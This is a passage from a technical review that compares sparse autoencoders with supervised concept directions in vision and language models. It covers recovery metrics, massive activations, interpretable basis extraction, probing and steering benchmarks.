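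These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them, but not how often this happens in real networks, where the number of features is unknown and they may be correlated, curved or differently distributed. Recovery also depends heavily on the design of the data. When Heap and colleagues used only 512 features in 256 dimensions, SAEs recovered them almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) also report that their method recovers the known reading and writing directions in toy settings.

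Reconstruction may still help to rank SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the same four SAE types, at two sparsity levels each, on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset with correlated features. The average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. SAEs with higher explained variance almost always had higher average cosines (a rank correlation of 0.98 across the eight results). But one SAE explained 89 per cent of the variance with an average cosine of only 0.49, so high explained variance doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered the true features well.

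It is unclear whether TopK's success carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because TopK SAEs with random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones on Gemma 2 2B. But they also argue that these scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found real features. If so, the similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find them.

### Agreement between training runs

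If a latent reflects something in the network, retraining the SAE from different random weights should usually produce it again. Paulo and Belrose tested this in a 2025 paper, separate from their odd-one-out study. They found that only about 30 per cent of the latents recurred on Llama 3 8B, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). SAEs with a penalty on coefficient size agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

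Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if its writing direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. Chance can't produce such matches in layers this large, so the shared latents must reflect the activations in some way. But they may reflect only the input, because SAEs trained on a random network could also learn matching latents for its input tokens.

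A latent that one SAE learns and another doesn't may still be meaningful. Two SAEs could split mathematics differently, one into algebra and geometry and the other into school and university topics, and every latent could be interpretable. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 result by Gerasimov and colleagues that is consistent with this. Individual latents often failed to recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely did, and the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Instability matters more to anyone who treats a dictionary as the definitive list of a network's concepts, or who publishes an explanation based on one latent from one run.

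### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much a language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In seven of ten models, the top-ranked latents were less stable across runs than latents chosen at random. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

They trace this to *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Because of these values, the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers they studied.

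A TopK SAE can reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) in many ways. Suppose PC1 points along the first axis, and the SAE must reconstruct (10, 0). One latent with the writing direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it, with activations of 8.33 each, because their second entries cancel. The top-k rule limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't favour either solution, and different training runs can learn different sets of latents.

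Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), which is a large error along the second axis, where the original activation was zero. The latent therefore looks important mainly because another latent was cancelling part of it. In four models, Delisle and Tan reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1.

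A penalty on activation size favours the single latent in the example, with a total of 10 instead of 16.7. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of recurring latents among the top 50 from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Another remedy, removing PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, raised this share from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models.

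Massive activations also inflate explained variance. If PC1 accounts for a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w₁) × unexplained share outside PC1.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variance. The SAEs scored 99.96 per cent on the usual measure of explained variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Comparisons of explained variance should therefore also report the error outside PC1. The same problem may affect Korznikov and colleagues' results, because PC1 accounted for 78 per cent of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B in Delisle and Tan's data. The two groups used different text and training settings, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

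Average detection or description scores are probably less affected, because the unstable latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 make up only about 1 per cent of each dictionary and a random sample contains few of them. A study that selects latents by their effect on the model could end up with a sample made up almost entirely of these unstable latents.

Even with PC1 removed, the share of all latents that recurred across runs remained between 44 and 68 per cent. Massive activations therefore explain why the apparently most important latents fail to recur, but not most of the disagreement between runs.

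## Unsupervised and supervised bases compared in vision models

In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues scored an unsupervised and a supervised basis on the same networks using two measures, S1 and S2. Their unsupervised method, Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE), had the higher S1, which adds up the detection scores of all directions. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), the supervised method that Zhou, Sun and colleagues published in 2018, had the higher S2, which counts each concept only once.

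### How the two methods find their directions

UIBE looks for directions and thresholds that make each image patch activate only a few detectors, and it needs no labels for what they detect. A basis of perfect detectors should have this property, even with hundreds of them. If the detectors were for car, plane, sky, red and white, for example, a patch from a red car would activate only "car" and "red".

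Each detector is a soft switch,

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ·x − b)/M),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The detector fires when yᵢ is above 0.5, and M determines how gradually it switches on. UIBE first rescales the projections onto each direction to the same mean and variance, so that all detectors can share one b and one M. It starts from the natural basis and rotates it to minimise a weighted sum of four losses.

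The *sparsity loss* divides each patch's activations by their total, giving shares qᵢ, and takes the entropy of the shares. The entropy is 0 if one detector is fully on and all others are off, and 1 if two are fully on. The loss is therefore lowest when only one detector is active per patch, although the red car in the example needs two.

The entropy depends only on each detector's share of the total activation. Activations of 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 have the same entropy (0.57) as activations of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but in the first case no detector fires. The *maximum activation loss*, −Σ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ, is 3.89 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. It can't replace the sparsity loss, because it is 0 whenever every active detector is fully on, however many there are.

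A single detector that fired on every patch would satisfy both losses. The *inactive classifier loss* prevents this by penalising any detector that fires on less than a minimum share of the patches. In one typical setting with 512 detectors, the minimum was 0.14 per cent. Adding this loss raised S1 from well below that of the natural basis to well above it on both networks tested.

Finally, the *maximum margin loss*, 1/M, favours detectors whose outputs change gradually around the threshold. These detectors can produce confident outputs only if most patches lie well away from the threshold.

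UIBE also keeps its directions at right angles. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that independent concepts such as "car" and "red" need right angles to stay separate. Mutually exclusive concepts could in principle be more than 90 degrees apart, but the directions in a large basis can't all be much farther apart than that. Among 512 directions, the closest pair can be at most 90.1 degrees apart. They acknowledge that right angles don't suit positively correlated concepts, such as a car and its door.

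IBD needs an image dataset with a label for every pixel. It matches each activation to the part of the image it represents, gives the activation the labels found there, and trains one linear classifier per concept. The classifiers' directions don't have to be orthogonal.

Doumanoglou and colleagues measured the angles between IBD's directions to see if supervised concepts are close to orthogonal anyway. The average was 85.7 degrees on ResNet18 and 88.2 on VGG16BN, a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation. They take this as support for an orthogonal basis. The support is weak because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also close to orthogonal, averaging 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 2.5.

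The closest pair of directions for labelled concepts was 45.5 degrees apart on ResNet18 and 57.7 on VGG16BN, whereas the closest pair among 660 random directions would typically be about 79 degrees apart. Some labelled concepts therefore have clearly related directions, and no orthogonal basis can contain both directions in such a pair.

### The 2023 result

The comparison used the last spatial layer of the ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes and of the VGG16BN trained to recognise objects. Both layers have 512 dimensions, so the UIBE and natural bases had 512 directions each. IBD had 660, one for each object or part concept. UIBE was trained on all the images in Broden, but here its directions could only be given object and part labels.

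UIBE had a significantly higher S1 than IBD on both networks. IBD had a significantly higher S2 than UIBE on both, and the gap was larger on ResNet18. On VGG16BN, even the natural basis had a higher S1 than IBD. Doumanoglou and colleagues give these results only in charts.

Their explanation is that UIBE's sparsity loss can spread a concept over several directions, whereas IBD allows only one per concept. This would also explain UIBE's lower S2, because a second direction for "sky" leaves one fewer for other concepts.

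One direction is sometimes not enough to detect a concept. Suppose cars seen from the front have the activation (1, 0), cars seen from the side have (0, 1), other vehicles have (0.6, 0.6), and empty background has (0, 0). Two detectors, one along each axis with a threshold of 0.8, find every car and nothing else. No single direction can do this, because any flat boundary that separates both kinds of car from the background also puts the other vehicles on the cars' side.

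But one direction is sometimes enough for a concept with two separate clusters. Without the other vehicles in the example, a detector along the diagonal would work, because both kinds of car have a projection of 0.71 and the background has a projection of 0.

UIBE's lead over IBD on S1 is weak evidence that real concepts need several directions, because other differences between the methods could have produced it. The natural basis also beat IBD on VGG16BN, even though it has no sparsity loss to spread its directions over different parts of a concept.

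### Easy concepts, thresholds and size

IBD has to detect all 660 concepts, including rare objects and tiny parts that are hard to outline accurately. Each UIBE direction instead gets whichever label fits it best, so many directions can end up with easy labels such as "sky". Labeling directions this way could raise UIBE's S1 even if every concept had exactly one direction.

IBD's directions, unlike UIBE's, have fixed labels. If the direction for "headlight" overlaps better with whole cars than with headlights, it still counts only as a headlight detector. Relabeling IBD's directions with the procedure used for UIBE could not lower any direction's IoU on the training images and would probably raise S1 on the validation images.

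Leaving out the other categories may also have affected UIBE's scores. A later evaluation with all of Broden's categories found 201 different concepts in a UIBE basis for ResNet18, and 110 of them were scenes. These 110 scenes had 117 detectors between them, while 53 objects had 248. Without scene labels, a direction that detects bedrooms might instead count as another detector for "bed". Leaving out scenes therefore removes many of the concepts that would have counted towards UIBE's S2, and probably increases the number of repeated labels.

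The methods also set their thresholds differently. UIBE learned its thresholds without labels, the natural basis used a cutoff that kept the top 0.5 per cent of activations, and IBD took its thresholds from classifiers trained with at most 20 negative patches for every positive one. In real images, negatives may outnumber positives by 1,000 to one, so false alarms could far outnumber correct detections, as with the rare concept in the earlier table of scores. IBD's thresholds may therefore have been too low for rare concepts, although it also trained on especially difficult negatives, which would tend to raise them.

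The difference in basis size can't explain why UIBE scores higher than IBD on S1. S1 is a sum, so IBD's 148 extra directions could only have raised its score.

Size may have raised IBD's S2 score, but by at most 22 per cent of that score. Dropping its 148 weakest detectors would remove no more than 148/660 of the total, because the weakest detectors can't score above the average. A lead larger than this would need another explanation.

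### Using the network's own predictions

UIBE uses only the distribution of activations, so it may find directions that don't affect the network's predictions. In 2024, Doumanoglou and colleagues added a fifth loss to address this. To compute it, they move each patch's activation back to the threshold along the direction of every detector that fires. The network then makes a prediction from the altered activations, and the loss is lowest when this prediction is as uncertain as possible. The idea is that removing trees, benches and people from the activations for an image of a park should leave the network unable to classify the image as a park.

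| Basis | ResNet18 S1 / S2 | VGG16BN S1 / S2 | ResNet50 S1 / S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 35.52 / 18.26 | 34.72 / 11.86 | 90.82 / 16.24 |
| UIBE | 60.93 / 28.39 | 47.58 / 11.69 | 124.73 / 18.47 |
| UIBE with the new loss | 69.43 / 31.53 | 48.96 / 12.11 | 131.73 / 26.94 |

The new loss improved both scores on all three networks, though only slightly on VGG16BN. There, UIBE's S2 without the new loss was marginally lower than that of the natural basis. (The ResNet50 had learned to recognise actions, and its larger basis and different set of labels make its totals incomparable with the others.)

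These results involved some supervision. For ResNet18 and VGG16BN, Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the loss weights by searching for the highest S2 on images from Broden's training split. The search didn't use the final test data, but it did use the images' concept labels, so someone studying a network in a field without annotations couldn't repeat it.

The ResNet50 experiment reused the settings from ResNet18 without further tuning. The new loss still raised S2 by 46 per cent, the largest gain of the three, so tuning to each network is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. It is less clear how well the same settings would suit a very different network.

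The new loss also changed which concepts the basis detected. On ResNet18, the number of different scenes rose from 110 to 135, while the number of different objects fell from 53 to 46. On ResNet50, the number of different actions rose from 73 to 120. In both cases, the increase was in the kind of concept that the network had learned to classify. A test restricted to objects and parts, like the one in 2023, would miss most of this improvement.

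Doumanoglou and colleagues say that comparing the new bases with IBD gave similar findings to the earlier study, but they don't report the scores.

### Learning pairs of directions

The method Doumanoglou and colleagues introduced in 2025 learns a reading direction and a writing direction for each concept, and it no longer requires the reading directions to be at right angles.

With 448 directions on ResNet18, removing the orthogonality requirement lowered S1 from 54.3 to 40.9 and S2 from 26.4 to 19.1. Adding two further losses raised S1 to 47.1 and S2 to 29.0, so the final basis had a higher S2 than the orthogonal one but a lower S1. One loss concentrates on patches that activate many detectors, and the other penalises detectors that activate on too many patches.

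The method also uses the network's predictions differently. The 2024 loss altered a patch only along the directions of detectors that fired. The new loss, *uncertainty region alignment*, moves the patch to a point where every detector is exactly at its threshold, so each concept is neither clearly present nor clearly absent. It then trains the directions to make the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. An unconstrained variant moves the patch to the nearest such point, while a constrained one moves it only along the writing directions.

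The method estimates a writing direction by measuring how activations vary with the detector's projection, using only patches where the detector fires. If it used all patches, the estimated direction for "car" would partly point away from a mutually exclusive concept like "tree", because "tree" tends to be weak where "car" is strong.

The true writing directions in real networks are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore altered images step by step to make a detector respond more strongly, and recorded how the activations moved. They tested 100 randomly chosen detectors in each of two networks, using ten images per detector. About 90 per cent of the estimated writing directions had a cosine above 0.7 with the observed movement. Unrelated directions in spaces this large would have a cosine close to zero.

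The next table gives S1 and S2 on five networks, with as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

| Network | Natural | PCA | Pairs, unconstrained | Pairs, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 34.6 / 18.7 | 19.4 / 5.6 | 52.5 / 37.8 | 50.3 / 37.0 |
| EfficientNet | 35.9 / 7.1 | 48.0 / 3.1 | 40.4 / 19.1 | 37.0 / 19.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 84.6 / 14.3 | 69.9 / 4.2 | 170.8 / 32.1 | 92.7 / 31.2 |
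| VGG16 | 30.6 / 10.3 | 30.3 / 3.5 | 41.2 / 11.1 | 33.9 / 10.8 |
| ResNet50 | 90.4 / 16.6 | 74.3 / 3.6 | 209.2 / 33.0 | 126.5 / 36.0 |

The direction pairs had the highest S2 on every network, although their lead on VGG16 was small. With 384 directions instead of 512, non-negative matrix factorisation scored slightly higher than the pairs on VGG16 (9.7 against 9.4).

On EfficientNet, PCA had the highest S1 but by far the lowest S2. UIBE and IBD differed in the same way, but here both PCA and the direction pairs are unsupervised. PCA's S1 was high because many weak detectors shared a few labels. Its 1,280 directions had a mean IoU of only about 0.04, and their average precision as patch classifiers was 0.18, compared with 0.36 for the direction pairs. UIBE's detectors may be much better, but we can't conclude that from a high S1 alone.

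The thresholds were again set differently for each method. Each PCA direction fired on about 2 per cent of patches and each neuron on about 0.5 per cent, while the thresholds for the direction pairs were learned. (The paper gives the PCA setting as 20 per cent, but this is probably a misprint for 2, judging by the reported number of detectors firing per patch.) The results also depend on the training settings. On EfficientNet with 1,120 directions, requiring a wider margin around the thresholds raised S2 for the unconstrained pairs from 16.5 to 23.0.

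More interpretable directions did not always have a more consistent effect on the network's predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average consistency on ResNet18 was 0.74 for PCA, 0.69 for the neurons and 0.61 to 0.63 for the direction pairs. On VGG16, the pairs had the most consistent effect, and on the other three networks the differences were small. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that impure directions affect many classes and purer ones only a few. The measure records only how consistently a class becomes more or less likely, so even a high value can come from tiny changes.

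The constrained variant found many more directions with a statistically significant effect on at least one class. On EfficientNet, it found 673 such directions out of 1,120, compared with 107 for the unconstrained variant.

### Comparing the same concepts

The 2025 study also includes a fairer comparison with IBD on ResNet18. Doumanoglou and colleagues learned 512 constrained direction pairs, labelled them, and trained IBD classifiers only for the concepts that appeared among the labels, so IBD no longer had to detect hundreds of concepts that the unsupervised basis had missed. The reported averages imply that IBD had roughly 270 to 280 directions.

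They also tested two modified versions of the unsupervised basis. One merges all detectors with the same label into a group that fires when any of them does. The other keeps the directions but uses labels to choose thresholds that improve F1. (They don't report S1 or S2 for this version.)

| Basis | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 54.71 | 54.71 |
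| Direction pairs | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 50.29 | 36.99 |
| Direction pairs, merged | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 30.77 | 30.77 |
| Direction pairs, refitted thresholds | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | – | – |

IBD scored higher on both S1 and S2 with little more than half as many directions, so its lead on S2 can't be due to having more directions. Its higher S1 score is consistent with the idea that IBD scored lower in 2023 largely because its concepts were harder to detect.

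This test used a different unsupervised method and labels from more categories than the earlier test, so it is not an exact repeat. The best 2024 basis had an S1 of 69.43 on ResNet18, higher than IBD's 54.71 here, but that basis had its own set of labels, and IBD might also have scored higher on those.

Merging detectors that share a label tests the claim that they cover different parts of a concept. Recall rose from 0.20 to 0.35, which supports the claim, but the region scores do not support it. If the detectors covered separate parts without false alarms, the merged IoUs would add up to the original S1, 50.29. They added up to 30.77, which is less than the 36.99 from keeping just the best detector for each label.

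Adding a detector to a group lowers the IoU only if the new region contains very few correct pixels. To lower an IoU of 0.13, roughly the average for the best detectors, the detector must add more than seven false pixels for each correct one. So for many concepts, the extra detectors seem to have added mostly false pixels.

Precision stayed at 0.73, which may seem odd. The classification and region scores must come from quite different tests, because IBD's average F1 of 0.68 would correspond to an IoU of about 0.5 on the same test, but its reported mean IoU is 0.20. The classification test may have included fewer patches without the concept. Enlarging the coarse activation map to full size could also have blurred the edges of the detected regions.

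Better-calibrated thresholds explain part of the advantage of IBD's supervised directions. Refitting the thresholds of the unsupervised directions raised their F1 from 0.29 to 0.49, about halfway to IBD's 0.68. IBD's directions also ranked patches better. Their average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the unsupervised directions.

The sparsity objective probably made the unsupervised thresholds too strict. On average, a patch activated 3.08 supervised detectors but only 1.28 unsupervised ones, even though there were nearly twice as many unsupervised detectors. Broden can label a patch with a scene, an object, a part and a material at once, so one detector per patch is too few.

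Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared the influence of unsupervised and supervised writing directions, using the difference of class means for the supervised ones. The supervised direction had the stronger effect in 34 per cent of the combinations of concept and class. Because this is below 50 per cent, they conclude that supervised directions have less influence than unsupervised ones.

However, their formula counts a win for the supervised direction only if it is more influential than *every* unsupervised direction with the same label. With two unsupervised directions of equal influence to it, the supervised direction would win a third of the time rather than half. Each label had just under two unsupervised directions on average, so if all directions were equally influential and there were no ties, the supervised direction would win at least about 35 per cent of the time. The result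 is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of direction differ in influence.

### What a matched comparison would require

The 2025 comparison uses the same concepts for both bases but allows IBD only one direction per concept. A test of whether concepts need several directions must allow supervised methods to use several too. One way is to divide a concept's training patches into clusters and fit a classifier to each. If each concept had as many clusters as it has directions in the unsupervised basis, such as three for "sky", the two bases would be the same size.

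Every threshold should come from the same rule. One test could choose each threshold to maximize IoU on the training images, which would show how good the directions are when labels are available to calibrate them. A second test could set the thresholds so that every detector fires on the same share of patches, which needs no labels and is closer to how someone would use an unsupervised basis.

The researchers would then merge the regions for each concept and report its validated IoU separately, recording zero for any concept without a detector. A total would again not show whether a basis did well on many concepts or on a few easy ones.

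Suppose the merged IoU for "sky" is 0.45 with three unsupervised directions, 0.40 with one supervised direction and 0.50 with three supervised directions. Using several directions would then help, as Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest, but learning them with labels would raise the IoU further. If one supervised direction also reached 0.50, the unsupervised basis would have split "sky" across several directions unnecessarily. The results could easily differ between concepts.

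### Concepts that don't fit a single direction

Rocchi and colleagues compare supervised directions with SAEs in a way that allows for concepts split between latents. They check whether a supervised direction lies in the *cone* of a few latents, which is the set of all directions those latents can produce with non-negative weights. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.8, 0.6) but not (0.8, −0.6).

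Rebuilding a direction from a combination of latents means little unless the combination uses only a few of them. A dictionary of 1,024 latents that included both directions along every axis of a 512-dimensional space could rebuild any direction in that space exactly, whether or not its latents were meaningful.

A comparison based on cones could also count a supervised direction as recovered even when that direction detects its concept poorly. In the earlier example of cars seen from the front and the side, the cone of the two axes contains the diagonal, but a detector along the diagonal would also fire on the other vehicles, while two separate detectors would not.

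Some concepts may not consist of a fixed number of directions. For example, Barez and colleagues mention concepts with curved representations in their 2026 survey. Suppose a concept's patches lie along a quarter of a unit circle. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 covers 52 degrees of the arc, so two detectors can cover the whole concept. With a threshold of 0.97, each detector covers only 28 degrees, so the concept needs four.

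A strict threshold or a strong sparsity loss could produce several directions with the same label from one continuous concept. Neither S1 nor S2 can distinguish this from a concept with several separate parts. Doumanoglou and colleagues' 2025 method assumes that each concept has a single direction and excludes concepts that occupy whole subspaces. One could tell the two cases apart by looking at patches that lie between two detectors with the same label. If the concept is continuous, there should be many such patches, and they should change gradually from one detector's examples to the other's.

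## Unsupervised dictionaries and supervised directions compared in language models

Text has no outlined regions to compare a detector with, so researchers judge directions in language models by how well they classify passages, how well they steer what the model writes, or how precisely they change one part of a known computation. The unsupervised directions usually come from an SAE. Supervised directions have mostly been better at classification, while steering results depend heavily on which supervised method and which SAE latents the researchers chose.

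### Probing with scarce, skewed, noisy or shifted data

If an SAE's latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data than one that uses the raw activations, because it has fewer irrelevant patterns to choose from. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They classified each text from the activation of its last token, mostly in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

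The SAE probes were sparse, fitted to only the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all using the model's activations directly.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks a method for each task by its AUC on validation data, because picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would inflate the result. They ran the simulation once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

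SAE probes did not help under harder conditions either. The researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. The practitioner chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks in these tests, but adding them gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the labels. This made the validation labels unreliable too, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

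The last test covered eight tasks and used texts that differed systematically from the training texts, such as translations or versions with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant helped only a little. On two of three tasks, cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised its AUC by 0.024 and 0.052.

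These results are good evidence that current SAEs don't make probing easier. They are weaker evidence about whether latents correspond to real concepts, because Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues in 2024 found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using probes that took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat last-token baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. When the baselines could also combine information from several tokens through a learned weighted average, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so they are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the apparent advantage came from a weak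 baseline.

### Detecting and steering the same concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from public descriptions of an SAE's latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. The supervised methods trained on these 144 examples. The test set had about 72 new examples, including "hard negatives" that used a related word in a different sense.

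To test steering, they added a multiple of each direction to Gemma's activations while it answered ten general instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and reported the score on the other five.

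The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Labelled examples per concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 144 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 144 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 144 | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0 | 0.695 | 0.165 |
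| Prompting | 0 | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Using labels to choose the SAE latent closed about nine-tenths of the detection gap between the SAE and the difference of means. Most of the SAE's deficit therefore seems to come from poor descriptions of its latents rather than the lack of a suitable one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

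However, the data may exaggerate the benefit of labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a method trained on these examples could score well partly by recognising which model wrote the text. The hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, limit this advantage but don't remove it. A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, did almost as well as the SAE latent chosen with labels.

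AUC can also remain high despite many false positives when a concept is rare. Wu and colleagues therefore added 3,600 negative examples, which reduced the share of positives to about 1 per cent, and computed F1 scores. The methods' ranking changed little.

The steering results depend on more than supervision. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE latent, while the difference of means detected as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well. This is expected if the probe finds a reading direction and the difference of means is closer to the writing direction. Choosing the SAE latent with labels did not improve steering either, because the labels were used to find a good detector.

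ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering with it. During training, it adds the direction to the activations with a strength that depends on how strongly the direction detects the concept, and it adjusts the direction to make the labelled responses more likely. Of the methods that use a single direction, ReFT-r1 was by far the best at steering. Another supervised method, which learned a vector only to make those responses more likely, had a steering score of 0.026.

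The average scores also hide variation between concepts. The difference of means beat the SAE latent on 59 per cent of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting, which uses no direction, outperformed every direction at steering.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

A latent can detect a word well without making the model more likely to write it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that earlier tests steered with many latents of this kind. They compute two scores for each latent from the 20 tokens it promotes most directly, which they find by multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output weights.

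The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. The *output score* measures what happens when they greatly amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". For the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it.

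One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Across the Gemma models, high input scores were typical in early layers, while high output scores were typical in late layers. Few latents scored highly on both.

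Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test from *AXBENCH* on Gemma 2 9B, dropping latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, result from Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, result from Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
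| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement for their filtered latents over the results from Wu and colleagues. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, the stricter filter raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by 21 per cent at layer 31. The rest of the improvement must have another cause, possibly their steering method. They raise the latent's activation inside the SAE and pass on the reconstruction, whereas Wu and colleagues add the decoder direction to the original activation.

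The filter may also make the test easier. Each latent stands for one concept, so dropping latents drops their concepts from the SAE's average, while the averages for the supervised methods still include them. The supervised methods might score higher too on the concepts that remain. At layer 20, the filtered latents reached 87 per cent of ReFT-r1's score. (The published figure of 90.7 per cent matches a comparison with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes the model's weights.)

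Still, the results weaken the conclusion that SAEs are poor at steering. A random or badly described latent is a poor choice, but the output score can identify better ones without labelled examples of the concept. A fair test would apply every method to the same filtered concepts.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest another reason why single latents steer poorly. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that concepts such as temperature and the days of the week lie along curves, and that an SAE may use different latents for different parts of a curve. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, adding Thursday's direction to the activation for Wednesday would give a point at an angle halfway between the two days but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either, where no day lies.

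A single supervised direction has a similar limitation. Adding the difference between Thursday and Wednesday turns Wednesday into Thursday, but adding the same difference to Saturday does not give Sunday. Bhalla and colleagues got smooth changes in the model's output by moving between the average activations for neighbouring values. This method requires labelled examples of each value.

### Fitting a supervised direction inside an SAE

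The two approaches can also be combined. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studied whether attributes such as a speaker's first language influenced the grades given by two systems that assess spoken English, one based on BERT and one on Whisper. They trained linear classifiers for these attributes on the ordinary activations and, separately, on an SAE's latents, then used the SAE's decoder to convert the directions found in the latents back into the activation space.

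The SAE made the concepts easier for a linear classifier to recover, but the grades appeared less sensitive to the converted directions, especially in layers with few dimensions. The first result differs from what Kantamneni and colleagues found, though the setting is quite different and the classifier could use the whole dictionary instead of a few chosen latents.

The lower sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault. An ordinary classifier's direction is a reading direction, whereas the decoder builds the converted one from writing directions, so some of the lost sensitivity could have been spurious, like the apparent effect of boats on the harbour score in the earlier example. But as Labroo and colleagues acknowledge, the SAE may also fail to reconstruct the part of the activation that affects the grade.

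### Controlling a known computation

Researchers sometimes know in advance which information a model needs for a task. In indirect object identification, for instance, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by identifying the name that appears only once. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries for this task. Chanin describes these dictionaries as a ground truth to compare SAEs against.

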